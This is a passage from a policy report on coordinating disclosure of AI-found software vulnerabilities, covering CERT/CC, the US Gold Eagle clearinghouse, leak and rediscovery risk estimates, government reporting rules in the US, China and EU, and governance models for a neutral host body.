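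If a vendor does not respond, CERT/CC still publishes a note at the deadline, describing the flaw and anything users can do to protect themselves without a patch. The note lists the vendors CERT/CC contacted and marks as "unknown" those that have not said whether their products are affected, so customers can see which ones to ask. It does not include exploit code. In 2004 CERT/CC went further and advised people to "use a different browser" because of a flaw in the most popular one. That was controversial, and CERT/CC's guide acknowledges that it would be much harder to tell people to drive a different car or use a different bank.

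CERT/CC earned trust partly by handling flaws that no single vendor could fix. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could corrupt the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and send visitors to fake sites. Dozens of vendors' products had the same weakness, so an early patch from one vendor would have endangered the others' customers. CERT/CC helped coordinate the vendors, and many released patches together on 8 July. The details of the flaw became public 13 days later, before many users had installed the patches.

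Unpublished CERT/CC advisories have leaked at least once. In March 2003, someone using the name hack4life posted several to a public mailing list. Researchers and vendors kept working with CERT/CC afterwards. This suggests that a coordinator with a long record can survive a leak, though a new host would have no such record.

### The Tor case

CERT/CC's parent institute created a different trust problem. The Tor network hides which websites people visit by passing their traffic through several computers run by volunteers. In January 2015 federal agents arrested Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, an online drug market reached through Tor. Farrell's lawyers asked the court to make the government reveal more about how it had identified him.

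Judge Richard Jones, of the federal court in Seattle, refused the request on 23 February 2016. According to his order, the Software Engineering Institute had been researching the Tor network with Defense Department funding, and identified Farrell's internet address while running its own computers on the network. Law enforcement obtained the information from the institute by subpoena. Jones held that Farrell had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the address, because Tor users must disclose their addresses to strangers who run the network's computers.

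The order names the institute, not CERT/CC. It also does not establish that the FBI paid for the attack, which the nonprofit Tor Project had alleged and the FBI had disputed. Because Jones denied the request for more material, the order leaves open what else the institute collected and how closely it worked with investigators.

Refusing state money would not have protected the institute from the subpoena, since one can be served just as easily on a private charity or a software company. The funding mattered because it paid for the research that produced the data. The institute was also asking strangers to trust it with secret flaws, and someone who had found a flaw in privacy software could reasonably wonder whether the institute's other researchers would exploit it.

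A host could reduce this risk by keeping attack research on live networks out of the organisation and by deleting reporters' identities once it no longer needed them. It could also publish how many legal demands it received. But it has to keep the details of an unpatched flaw until someone fixes it, so a court could always order it to hand over some of its most dangerous records.

### What Trump ordered

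President Donald Trump created Gold Eagle through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days from 2 June to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury had to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the President. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily.

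The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Officials gave more detail on a press call covered in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The table compares their account with the three tasks in section 2(d).

| Wording of section 2(d) | What officials reported in July |
|---|---|
| "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities" | Gold Eagle had begun to coordinate "scanning verifications" |
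| "discovers and validates such vulnerabilities" | It was receiving and validating reports, and would use models such as Mythos in the search |
| "coordinates and prioritizes remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches" | Government and industry engineers were working on priorities and fixes; a way to distribute findings without leaks was still under construction |

Combining the search for flaws with the coordination of other people's reports is ambitious because the two jobs can conflict. Trump gave the clearinghouse no new power to demand a model, a report or a patch. He made the order subject to available funding, and the White House said Gold Eagle used "existing authorities and resources".

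The Treasury houses Gold Eagle. CISA links it to the existing disclosure system, and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, helps manage the clearinghouse. The NSA's role is less clear. The Treasury had to consult it, among other agencies, but the White House did not mention it at the launch. As an intelligence agency, the NSA could use unpatched flaws for spying, so finders will want to know whether it can see their reports. Separate rules govern which flaws the government may keep for its own use.

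Another part of the order has the NSA's director decide which AI models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. If Gold Eagle could use that access, it would have a head start that no private host could expect. Trump did not say that it could, and developers are free to decline to give access.

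### How a report gets through

Gold Eagle's main working part is the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), the software that Akrites adapted. Anyone can use it to report a flaw, even anonymously, according to the law firm Steptoe. Reporters who leave contact details can join the discussion with the vendor.

According to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), CISA's analysts check each report against existing CVEs, old cases and publications to make sure the flaw is new, then open a case and put the researcher in touch with the vendor. The vendor checks whether the claim is true. If necessary, a laboratory assesses how much damage the flaw could do.

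Gold Eagle is meant to reduce the number of reports that reach this stage. Jamison (2026) explained in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle removes duplicates and helps validate the rest, and that reports meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. In August, the Software Engineering Institute described a slightly different arrangement to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, in which VINCE itself receives the mass of AI-generated reports, software ranks them, and CERT/CC gets those that may need coordination. In both arrangements, analysts still have to deal with the cases that get through.

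Finders could easily be confused about where to report a vulnerability. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), quotes CISA's advice to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure, while Gold Eagle handles reports of vulnerabilities found with AI. Many researchers now use AI for part of a search and check the result by hand, so the distinction may not help them much.

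The government's description also became more modest over the summer. In July the White House called Gold Eagle "a new operational model for cyber defense". In a fact sheet of 14 August, CISA called it "a software capability" for receiving, validating and deduplicating reports. That would be useful, but it covers much less than Trump ordered.

### What the launch left unsettled

The government has not named the companies taking part in the programme, although Anthropic has said it would join, according to an earlier report in Cybersecurity Dive. If a model found a flaw in the controller that runs a town's water pumps, nobody outside the programme would know whether the controller's manufacturer takes part, or whether the town would be entitled to a warning.

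It is also unclear why Gold Eagle would have scanned that controller rather than another. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no explanation of how the clearinghouse would choose software to test or whether it would share every flaw in the same way. The manufacturer might want to warn its other customers, but the government has not said whether participants may do that or how long they must keep a finding secret. It also has not said whether the manufacturer would have to write a patch or whether the town would have to install it.

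A finder would want to read these rules before handing over an exploit. CERT/CC publishes its default disclosure deadline, so finders can predict roughly what will happen to their reports. Gold Eagle could have adopted the same deadline on its first day and made exceptions later.

### The experts' doubts

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked several specialists whether Gold Eagle would help. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, thought a well-run clearinghouse could provide "real value" by checking reports and removing duplicates before they reached maintainers. She was much less hopeful about coordinating searches, because researchers outside the programme would scan whatever they liked. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each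 other's scans.

Moussouris's most serious concern was staffing. She said that CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and reports could wait for weeks or even months. Better software would help with duplicates and obvious mistakes, but less with vendors that have never received a vulnerability report. CERT/CC's guide describes many of these vendors going through something like the stages of grief, and they need a person to talk them through it.

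Moussouris also shared Chainguard's worry about keeping too many unpatched flaws in one place. In her article, Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she asked why anyone would hack a thousand organisations if they could "hit one bug jackpot". She noted that access keys for CISA's own Amazon cloud accounts had been in a public GitHub repository for six months. That incident did not involve VINCE, but it is a reason not to assume that a government coordinator will be especially good at keeping secrets.

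Others objected to the Treasury's leadership. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which may explain the choice, but the Treasury does not usually coordinate vulnerability work. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said there was "no need for the government to step in" because companies were already doing the job well. He argued that if the government wanted a larger role, it should restaff CISA, which Congress had assigned to do this work, and rebuild its relationships with infrastructure operators. Stamos works in the industry he praised, but his point about CISA does not depend on how well private coordinators perform.

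Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought the worry about false reports was already somewhat out of date, since organisations had become better at using models like Mythos. He thought the government had a more important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government has information about foreign hackers that a private coordinator lacks, and could use it to say which patches are urgent. Moussouris doubted that one ranking of patches could suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, because each has different systems to protect. A clearinghouse could still warn all three that attackers were using a particular flaw and leave each to decide what to patch first.

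Little news since then helps settle these arguments. The agencies do not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many it confirmed or how many led to a fix. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving for a new job. One departure is weak evidence about Gold Eagle's performance, but CISA is losing an experienced official as it expands this work.

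Moussouris had asked the government to record repair rates and times before the programme grew, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. Before the launch, CyberScoop published *Found fast, fixed slow*, an opinion article on behalf of HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes. The article made a similar request for public data on validation rates, time to patch and how widely users adopt fixes.

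### How the two compare

Neither Gold Eagle nor CERT/CC can order a private company to fix its software. CERT/CC can embarrass a vendor by publishing a flaw, but it cannot fine one. The agencies behind Gold Eagle have powers that CERT/CC lacks. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and a bureau of the Treasury supervises national banks. These powers could speed up repairs in government, but they may also discourage banks from reporting their own flaws. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank that reported its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

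Companies sometimes choose not to tell the government about serious flaws before they become public. Google reported Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors, to Intel in June 2017. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's response team at the time, before news of the flaws became public in January 2018. Participation in Gold Eagle is also voluntary, so companies could withhold a similarly serious flaw from it.

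CERT/CC has the advantage on trust, despite the leaked advisories and the Tor case, because it has almost four decades of working relationships and finders know its default deadline. Gold Eagle inherits some of that trust by using VINCE, but its participants still lack clear protection. Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*) that companies might hesitate to report unpatched flaws without that protection. The programme relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress had revived only until the end of September 2026.

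Gold Eagle should be faster at sorting large numbers of reports, but the whole process won't be faster if the reports then wait for an analyst. Under a deadline of 45 days from the first report, a case that waited three weeks would leave the vendor only 24 days to write a patch. If the coordinator instead counted the 45 days from when an analyst picked up the case, the vendor would have the full 45 days, but the flaw would stay secret for 66. Hiring more analysts would shorten the wait without reducing the vendor's time or delaying disclosure.

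A change of government threatens Gold Eagle more directly. A future president could revoke the executive order in a day, and the current one could move the clearinghouse to another agency or stop paying attention to it. CERT/CC has operated under every administration since Ronald Reagan's. It is part of a university-run research centre, which gives it some distance from politics, though it still needs federal contracts. Political funding battles have hurt even the CVE numbering system, according to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026).

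By building on VINCE, the government has also made CERT/CC more exposed to Gold Eagle's problems. If thousands of AI-generated reports arrive and there is no money for more analysts, CERT/CC's older work will slow down too, and researchers who stop getting replies may go back to publishing flaws themselves, as they did on Bugtraq.

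## Keeping unpatched flaws secret, and the claims of governments

A coordinator with a backlog has to keep more flaws secret for longer, because each finding stays private while it waits for a reviewer or a patch. A host body that took over Anthropic's open-source work would start with tens of thousands of candidate flaws. Criminals would want to steal them. Governments would be interested too, and some could learn about part of the collection through the companies that the host has to warn.

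### Why a store of flaws is a target

Moussouris's worry about a "bug jackpot" applies to any store of unpatched flaws, because anyone who steals it gets a way into every organisation that runs the affected software, and such thefts have already happened.

In 2015 Mozilla announced that an intruder had been reading private reports in Bugzilla, its system for tracking bugs in Firefox. The intruder had taken over the account of a user with special access, who had used the same password on another website. The intruder opened about 185 private reports, 53 of them about severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had released fixes for 43 of the 53 by the time the intruder learned of them. Three of the other ten stayed unfixed for more than four months. Mozilla believed that the intruder had used a flaw described in the reports to attack Firefox users.

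A theft from the NSA did far more harm. The NSA had used EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, for more than five years, according to the Washington Post, and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May the WannaCry worm used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals. The patch was two months old by then, which shows that a stolen exploit can remain dangerous well after the embargo ends.

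People can also profit from early knowledge of a flaw without breaking into anything. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares before publishing the findings. A host would have to bar its staff and reviewers from trading on unpublished flaws. It would also have to publish its rules for early warnings, because companies that get protection first, as Athena's members do with their private builds, gain an advantage over their competitors.

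### How many people can know

If each recipient of a finding has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* recipients keep the secret is 0.99^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − 0.99^*n*. This is about 5% for five recipients, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100.

The 1% is only an assumption, but the formula shows how much careful vetting helps. To keep the chance of a leak below 10%, a host could tell at most ten recipients, or 105 if vetting cut each recipient's chance of leaking to 0.1%. The host would have to count everyone who can read the message, since one "recipient" may be a company where hundreds of people have access.

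Leaks are not fully independent either. If 20 recipients use the same email provider, one break-in there could expose them all. If each recipient's risk is still 1%, this shared exposure makes a leak of any one finding somewhat less likely than the formula gives, but a single leak may expose hundreds of findings at once.

The October leak of the two PHP flaws, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, shows how hard it can be to work out what went wrong. Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). They may have seen a leaked report or found the flaws themselves.

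The second explanation is plausible because others had found at least one of the flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, notes that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, though it does not attribute their discoveries to AI. Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. Even if a host had told nobody about this flaw, it could still have become known through others.

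### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Researchers call this rediscovery, and two teams tried to measure it in 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of developers. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the developers' stock. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws behind them became public.

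In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often different people had reported the same flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Their earlier estimate, reported in Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, was 15% to 20% within a year, but they then found that some apparent duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice.

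The two studies' results differ partly because they covered different people. RAND's exploit developers looked for flaws they could keep using, and often used different methods from people who report bugs to vendors. RAND could also count only rediscoveries that became public, so the 5.7% would not include a rediscovery that a foreign spy agency kept secret.

If *r* is the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year, the chance within 90 days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(90/365). The table shows the 90-day chance for the two 2017 rates and for two higher, assumed rates.

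| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within 14 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 12.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 8.2% | 16% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 25% | 43% |

At the 2017 rediscovery rates, a 90-day embargo was fairly safe. At a rate of 50% a year, someone else would find about one flaw in six before the deadline. That person might be another defender, so the chance of an attack is lower than the chance of rediscovery shown in the table.

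The formula also treats the risk of rediscovery as the same every day, although it varies. Ablon and Bogart measured a median rediscovery rate of 0.87% over 90-day periods, less than the 1.4% the formula gives. Herr and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Chrome and Android, where more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. AI probably makes the risk more uneven still, because many people will run a new model on the same popular code in the week of its release. A host using a restricted model should therefore worry less about day 90 than about the day a similar model becomes public.

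Nobody appears to have measured a yearly rate for AI-assisted searching, but several pieces of evidence suggest it is well above the 2017 figures. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that the list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that it was receiving duplicates daily, which had "never happened before". More people are also looking. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier.

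The rediscovery rate depends on how duplicate reports are spread across flaws, so it can't be calculated from Akrites' estimate that 30% of its reports were duplicates. If 30 of 100 reports are duplicates, the reports cover 70 separate flaws. The share of those flaws with a second finder would be 43% (30 of 70) if no flaw had more than two reports, but only 1.4% (1 of 70) if all the duplicates were of the same flaw.

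*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by the security company Aisle, comes closer to measuring rediscovery directly. The researchers asked ten small, cheap models to find 95 flaws that Aisle's AI system had already found in eight open-source projects. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code per flaw, and an attacker would first have to choose those files from the whole project. Aisle also sells a scanner and benefits if people think cheap models are good enough.

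The flaws that every model missed were mostly in C, the language of OpenSSL, cURL and much other critical software. Rediscovery may therefore be slower in the code where it would do most damage. There is also little sign so far that attackers are outpacing defenders. Lbath and colleagues found that the time between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack had not shortened noticeably in 2026, although records of confirmed attacks would miss any that nobody detected.

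A yearly rediscovery rate of 50% is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one for popular projects. At that rate, a host that told 20 recipients about a flaw and waited 90 days would have a 31% chance of losing the secret through a leak or rediscovery. With five recipients and 45 days, the chance would fall to about 13%.

### What the safeguards cost

Mozilla responded to the Bugzilla theft by reducing the number of people with special access and what each could do. A host could go further and show reviewers only the findings they are working on. But a reviewer who sees one report about a library may not notice that five others have the same cause, so the host would still need to search the whole store for duplicates. It could leave this to software that records every query, so that no single employee could browse or copy everything.

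Restricting access also keeps out people who could help. A firm that filters web traffic can't block an attack it knows nothing about, and a volunteer maintainer may need to ask a friend who understands the code better. That help is worth some risk of a leak, so the number of recipients should depend on what each can do with the warning.

Holding findings for less time reduces the danger from thieves and rival finders. It helped Mozilla, which had already fixed most of the severe flaws in the stolen reports. But fixes take time. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. More than half of those fixes would have come after a strict 90-day limit.

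A host could instead keep fewer findings by scanning only as fast as people can review and repair what it finds. It could also delete candidates that no one will review for months and run the scan again later, but the rescan would miss some of them. In the Aisle experiment, one attempt by a model found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four attempts. That loss may be acceptable for low-severity candidates, but a host would not want to lose track of a flaw that would likely let attackers into OpenSSL.

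Publishing hashes, as Anthropic does, is an easy way to make a host's claims checkable, but it does not prevent theft. Attackers learn where to look if the public entry also names the project, so a host should publish only the hash. The host should also add a long random number to the text before hashing it, to stop people guessing the text.

The host could also split its findings among separate stores, for example by region or industry. Suppose one store holds 10,000 flaws and has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. If five stores held 2,000 flaws each, with the same 2% chance, the chance of at least one break-in would rise to almost 10%. The expected loss would still be 200 flaws a year, but losing all 10,000 would take five separate break-ins. Splitting makes sense if losing everything at once would be far worse than several smaller losses, for example if defenders would then have to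 patch 10,000 flaws in a week, but not if the smaller stores can't afford good security. Splitting the findings also makes duplicates harder to spot.

### How the US government decides what to keep

US agencies find software vulnerabilities and buy others. They can tell the vendor about a flaw, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep it secret for spying or police work. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the government's procedure for deciding which to do, and "equities" are the interests agencies have at stake.

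Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency submits any flaw that is both new and not publicly known to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they can't agree, the decision goes to a board from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence and how likely others are to find it. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should hear within seven working days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

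The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how often others find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a board acting in good faith would seldom disclose flaws from the NSA's stock. Herr, who found higher rediscovery rates, told CyberScoop that the government should keep fewer flaws or examine its choices more aggressively. At RAND's rate, a flaw kept until its yearly review has about a one in 18 chance of being found and made public by someone else.

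AI also strengthens an argument for keeping flaws secret. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that if software contains so many flaws that an attacker can always find another, disclosing one gives the public only modest protection. Lbath and colleagues found no sign that old code was running out of flaws in 2026. But if flaws are that easy to find, a spy agency can also more easily replace one it discloses, so it loses less by disclosing it.

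The process binds only federal agencies, so a private host would have no obligations under it. The charter also exempts flaws that outside researchers report and that the government intends to disclose quickly, so a report sent to CISA for coordination should stay out of the process. However, a host would have to trust that the government intended to disclose the flaw quickly, and the NSA's role in Gold Eagle is still unclear. If the host were a federal agency, it would be bound by the process and might have to submit the flaws it discovered.

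The process probably also could not handle discoveries on this scale, because a board used to dozens of cases a year could not review thousands carefully. In its first public report on the subject, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 39 disclosures in 2023, ten of them flaws that the government had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not say how many flaws were still secret.

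### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not a patch exists. The same rule forbids anyone who finds a flaw from publishing exploit code or sharing an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's provider.

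A few months later, in November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used by programs all over the world, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. Most security specialists would call that good practice. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

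Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced how these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A finder therefore has to assume that Chinese spies could see a report while users are still unprotected, although the paper does not prove that they have used any particular one.

A host outside China would have no duty to report to the ministry, but it would still have to decide whether to warn a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw in, say, its phone or router. The Chinese state would learn of the flaw within two days of a warning, but without one nobody could fix the product, and the people left exposed would include many outside China. The host should usually warn the manufacturer when the flaw is in the manufacturer's own product. The choice is harder when dozens of companies share a vulnerable component,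 because warning one Chinese company would also reveal to the ministry a flaw in all the other companies' products. The host might then delay warning the Chinese company until the patch was nearly ready.

The rule would also limit who could work with the host. A researcher in China who found a flaw in OpenSSL could send it to OpenSSL's maintainers but not to a foreign clearinghouse, so the host would never see all the duplicates.

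### What the EU requires

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. They are narrower than China's, because a manufacturer must report a vulnerability only if attackers are already using it. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

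While the law was being negotiated in 2023, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that it would give many governments access to a running list of unpatched flaws. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let a national team delay sharing a report for security reasons. If every EU country's team and ENISA received a report, and each of these 28 recipients had a 1% risk of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 25%. The leak would do less damage than one involving an ordinary embargoed flaw, since at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, but many more could still learn of it.

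This duty would not cover a host's ordinary findings, because a flaw that a researcher finds in testing is not one that attackers are using. But if the host saw evidence of real attacks and told the manufacturer, its message would start the 24-hour deadline. The host should therefore say clearly whether it has such evidence.

The host could also have duties of its own. If it sold repaired software in Europe, it might count as a manufacturer. If it gave lasting support to particular open-source projects that businesses rely on, as a maintainer of last resort would, it might count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and does not face fines. A host that only found and passed on flaws would probably be neither, which is one more reason to keep those jobs separate from shipping code.

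### Whom to tell about broken cryptography

A host's hardest decision would be whom to tell about a flaw that no maintainer can patch. Two AI developers faced this decision in 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). It is not clear whether they found the same weaknesses. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so changing a few lines of code will not remove them, and users have to move to other methods. The US government's newer standards for resisting quantum computers, for example, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

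The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention telling any other government, standards body or software vendor directly. The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid after a US briefing, so at least one close ally relied on the US government for the information.

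There is a good case for this choice. The US government runs many of the systems at risk, can press suppliers to replace old cryptography, and can warn its allies. Telling more people would have been dangerous, because the secret has to last for years. It won't last indefinitely, though. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 50%, the chance that someone else would find a weakness within two years is 75%, and the companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

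But the NSA also intercepts communications, and few secrets would be more useful to it than a weakness in widely used encryption. It could have learned of one well before most people who rely on that encryption did. There is no evidence that it has exploited the findings, and the government announced their existence on 2 December. Because the companies are withholding the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the government had known by then.

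The government's warnings were also confusing. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone issued a notice describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A hospital IT manager who read both might not know how urgently to act.

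An independent host could have done some of this better. It could have kept a sealed record of what each company found and when, and published it once most users had moved. It could also have asked a few cryptographers from several countries to check the findings and agree on one public warning. Telling more governments would not have removed the conflict of interest, because defensive agencies often have close ties to intelligence agencies. Britain's, for example, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

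The decision is much easier when nobody depends on the broken system. In July Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, along with a new attack on a weakened form of the common cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that neither attack affected any system in use. A host could make it a rule to publish such results at once.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

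Secrecy can also protect people who report problems, and aviation has used it this way for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

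The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, although the FAA still pays for it.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic fills in a form describing what happened, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. At least two analysts read the report and may phone the reporter. They then send the strip back as proof of filing and remove details that could identify anyone before the report goes into a public database. NASA can send urgent warnings to the FAA but can't order anyone to act on them. It has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed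 a reporter's identity.

NASA's neutrality would do little to protect people who report if the FAA had not also limited its own power to punish them. FAA rules forbid using the reports for punishment, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which NASA refers to the authorities with the names attached. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way.

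A host could do the same for a bank that finds a flaw in its systems but fears its regulator. The bank would report the flaw to the host, and the host would tell the maintainers without naming the bank. For this to work, regulators would have to promise not to use such reports against the bank, and a host can't make that promise for them.

The NASA precedent is less useful for guarding the flaws themselves. Once NASA has removed the names from a report about a confusing chart, it can publish the report, and flying becomes safer as more pilots read it. Removing a bank's name from a report about a software flaw doesn't make the flaw any less dangerous, and the details may still identify the bank if only three banks use the product. NASA can also return the strip identifying the reporter after one phone call, whereas a host may need to ask the finder questions until the patch is ready. It could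 do this through an anonymous mailbox, so that a thief or a court that obtained the file would learn about the flaw but not who reported it.

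## Who controls the body: boards, members and founders

Whoever controls a host's board can rewrite its rules on secrecy, access and publication, so a promise to a bank or a maintainer depends on the people who could later change it. The companies that supply the models and most of the money will probably want board seats. A majority would bring back the conflicts of interest that the host was meant to remove, but the companies might not supply the models if they had no seats.

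### Five decisions

Founders with a majority can decide who joins. They could exclude a competitor, such as a small scanning company with better results than theirs, and cite security as the reason. They could also tolerate a founder that neglected flaws in its own products, since nobody else would have the votes to expel it. A board with no founders might admit a firm that the AI developers did not trust with working exploits, and the developers could then withhold their models without needing a vote.

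The board also sets the rules on who sees findings. Founders would be tempted to put themselves on the list for early warnings, and other companies might then join just to get those warnings too. Outside board members have less reason to favour the founders, but they may not know which firm can filter an attack out of web traffic or which supplier can reach most hospitals.

The choice of director probably matters more than any single board vote, because the director handles hundreds of cases that never reach the board. A director whom the founders can dismiss will hesitate to annoy them, even if the founders never complain. A board of academics and retired officials would avoid this problem, but it might choose a director whom no developer would trust with a restricted model.

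Suppose the host's figures show that most of one developer's reports were trivial, as cURL's maintainers found with OSS Scanner. Founders who controlled publication could delay the figures until the developer had released a newer model, then dismiss them as out of date. A board without developers would be more willing to publish, but it would be more likely to make mistakes because developers would have less reason to share or explain their data.

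Members and maintainers will also disagree about how serious a flaw is, whether a patch is good enough and when to publish. If members controlled the board, they would be judging their own disputes with volunteer maintainers. But a member with no say in the process could ignore the ruling and publish the flaw itself.

### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*. Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash so that other members can recognise copies, and each company decides whether to remove them. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts about 2.4 million hashes and 39 members, including Anthropic and GitHub. Like a vulnerability clearinghouse,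 GIFCT pools sensitive findings from competitors, and outsiders can't easily check them.

In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Later that year GIFCT announced that it would become independent of its parent companies. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *Introduction HR Toolkit*, it completed the change in 2020 by hiring its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, a former US counterterrorism official. The four founders kept every seat on the board. A new Independent Advisory Committee, with members from governments, universities and civil society, could advise but not vote.

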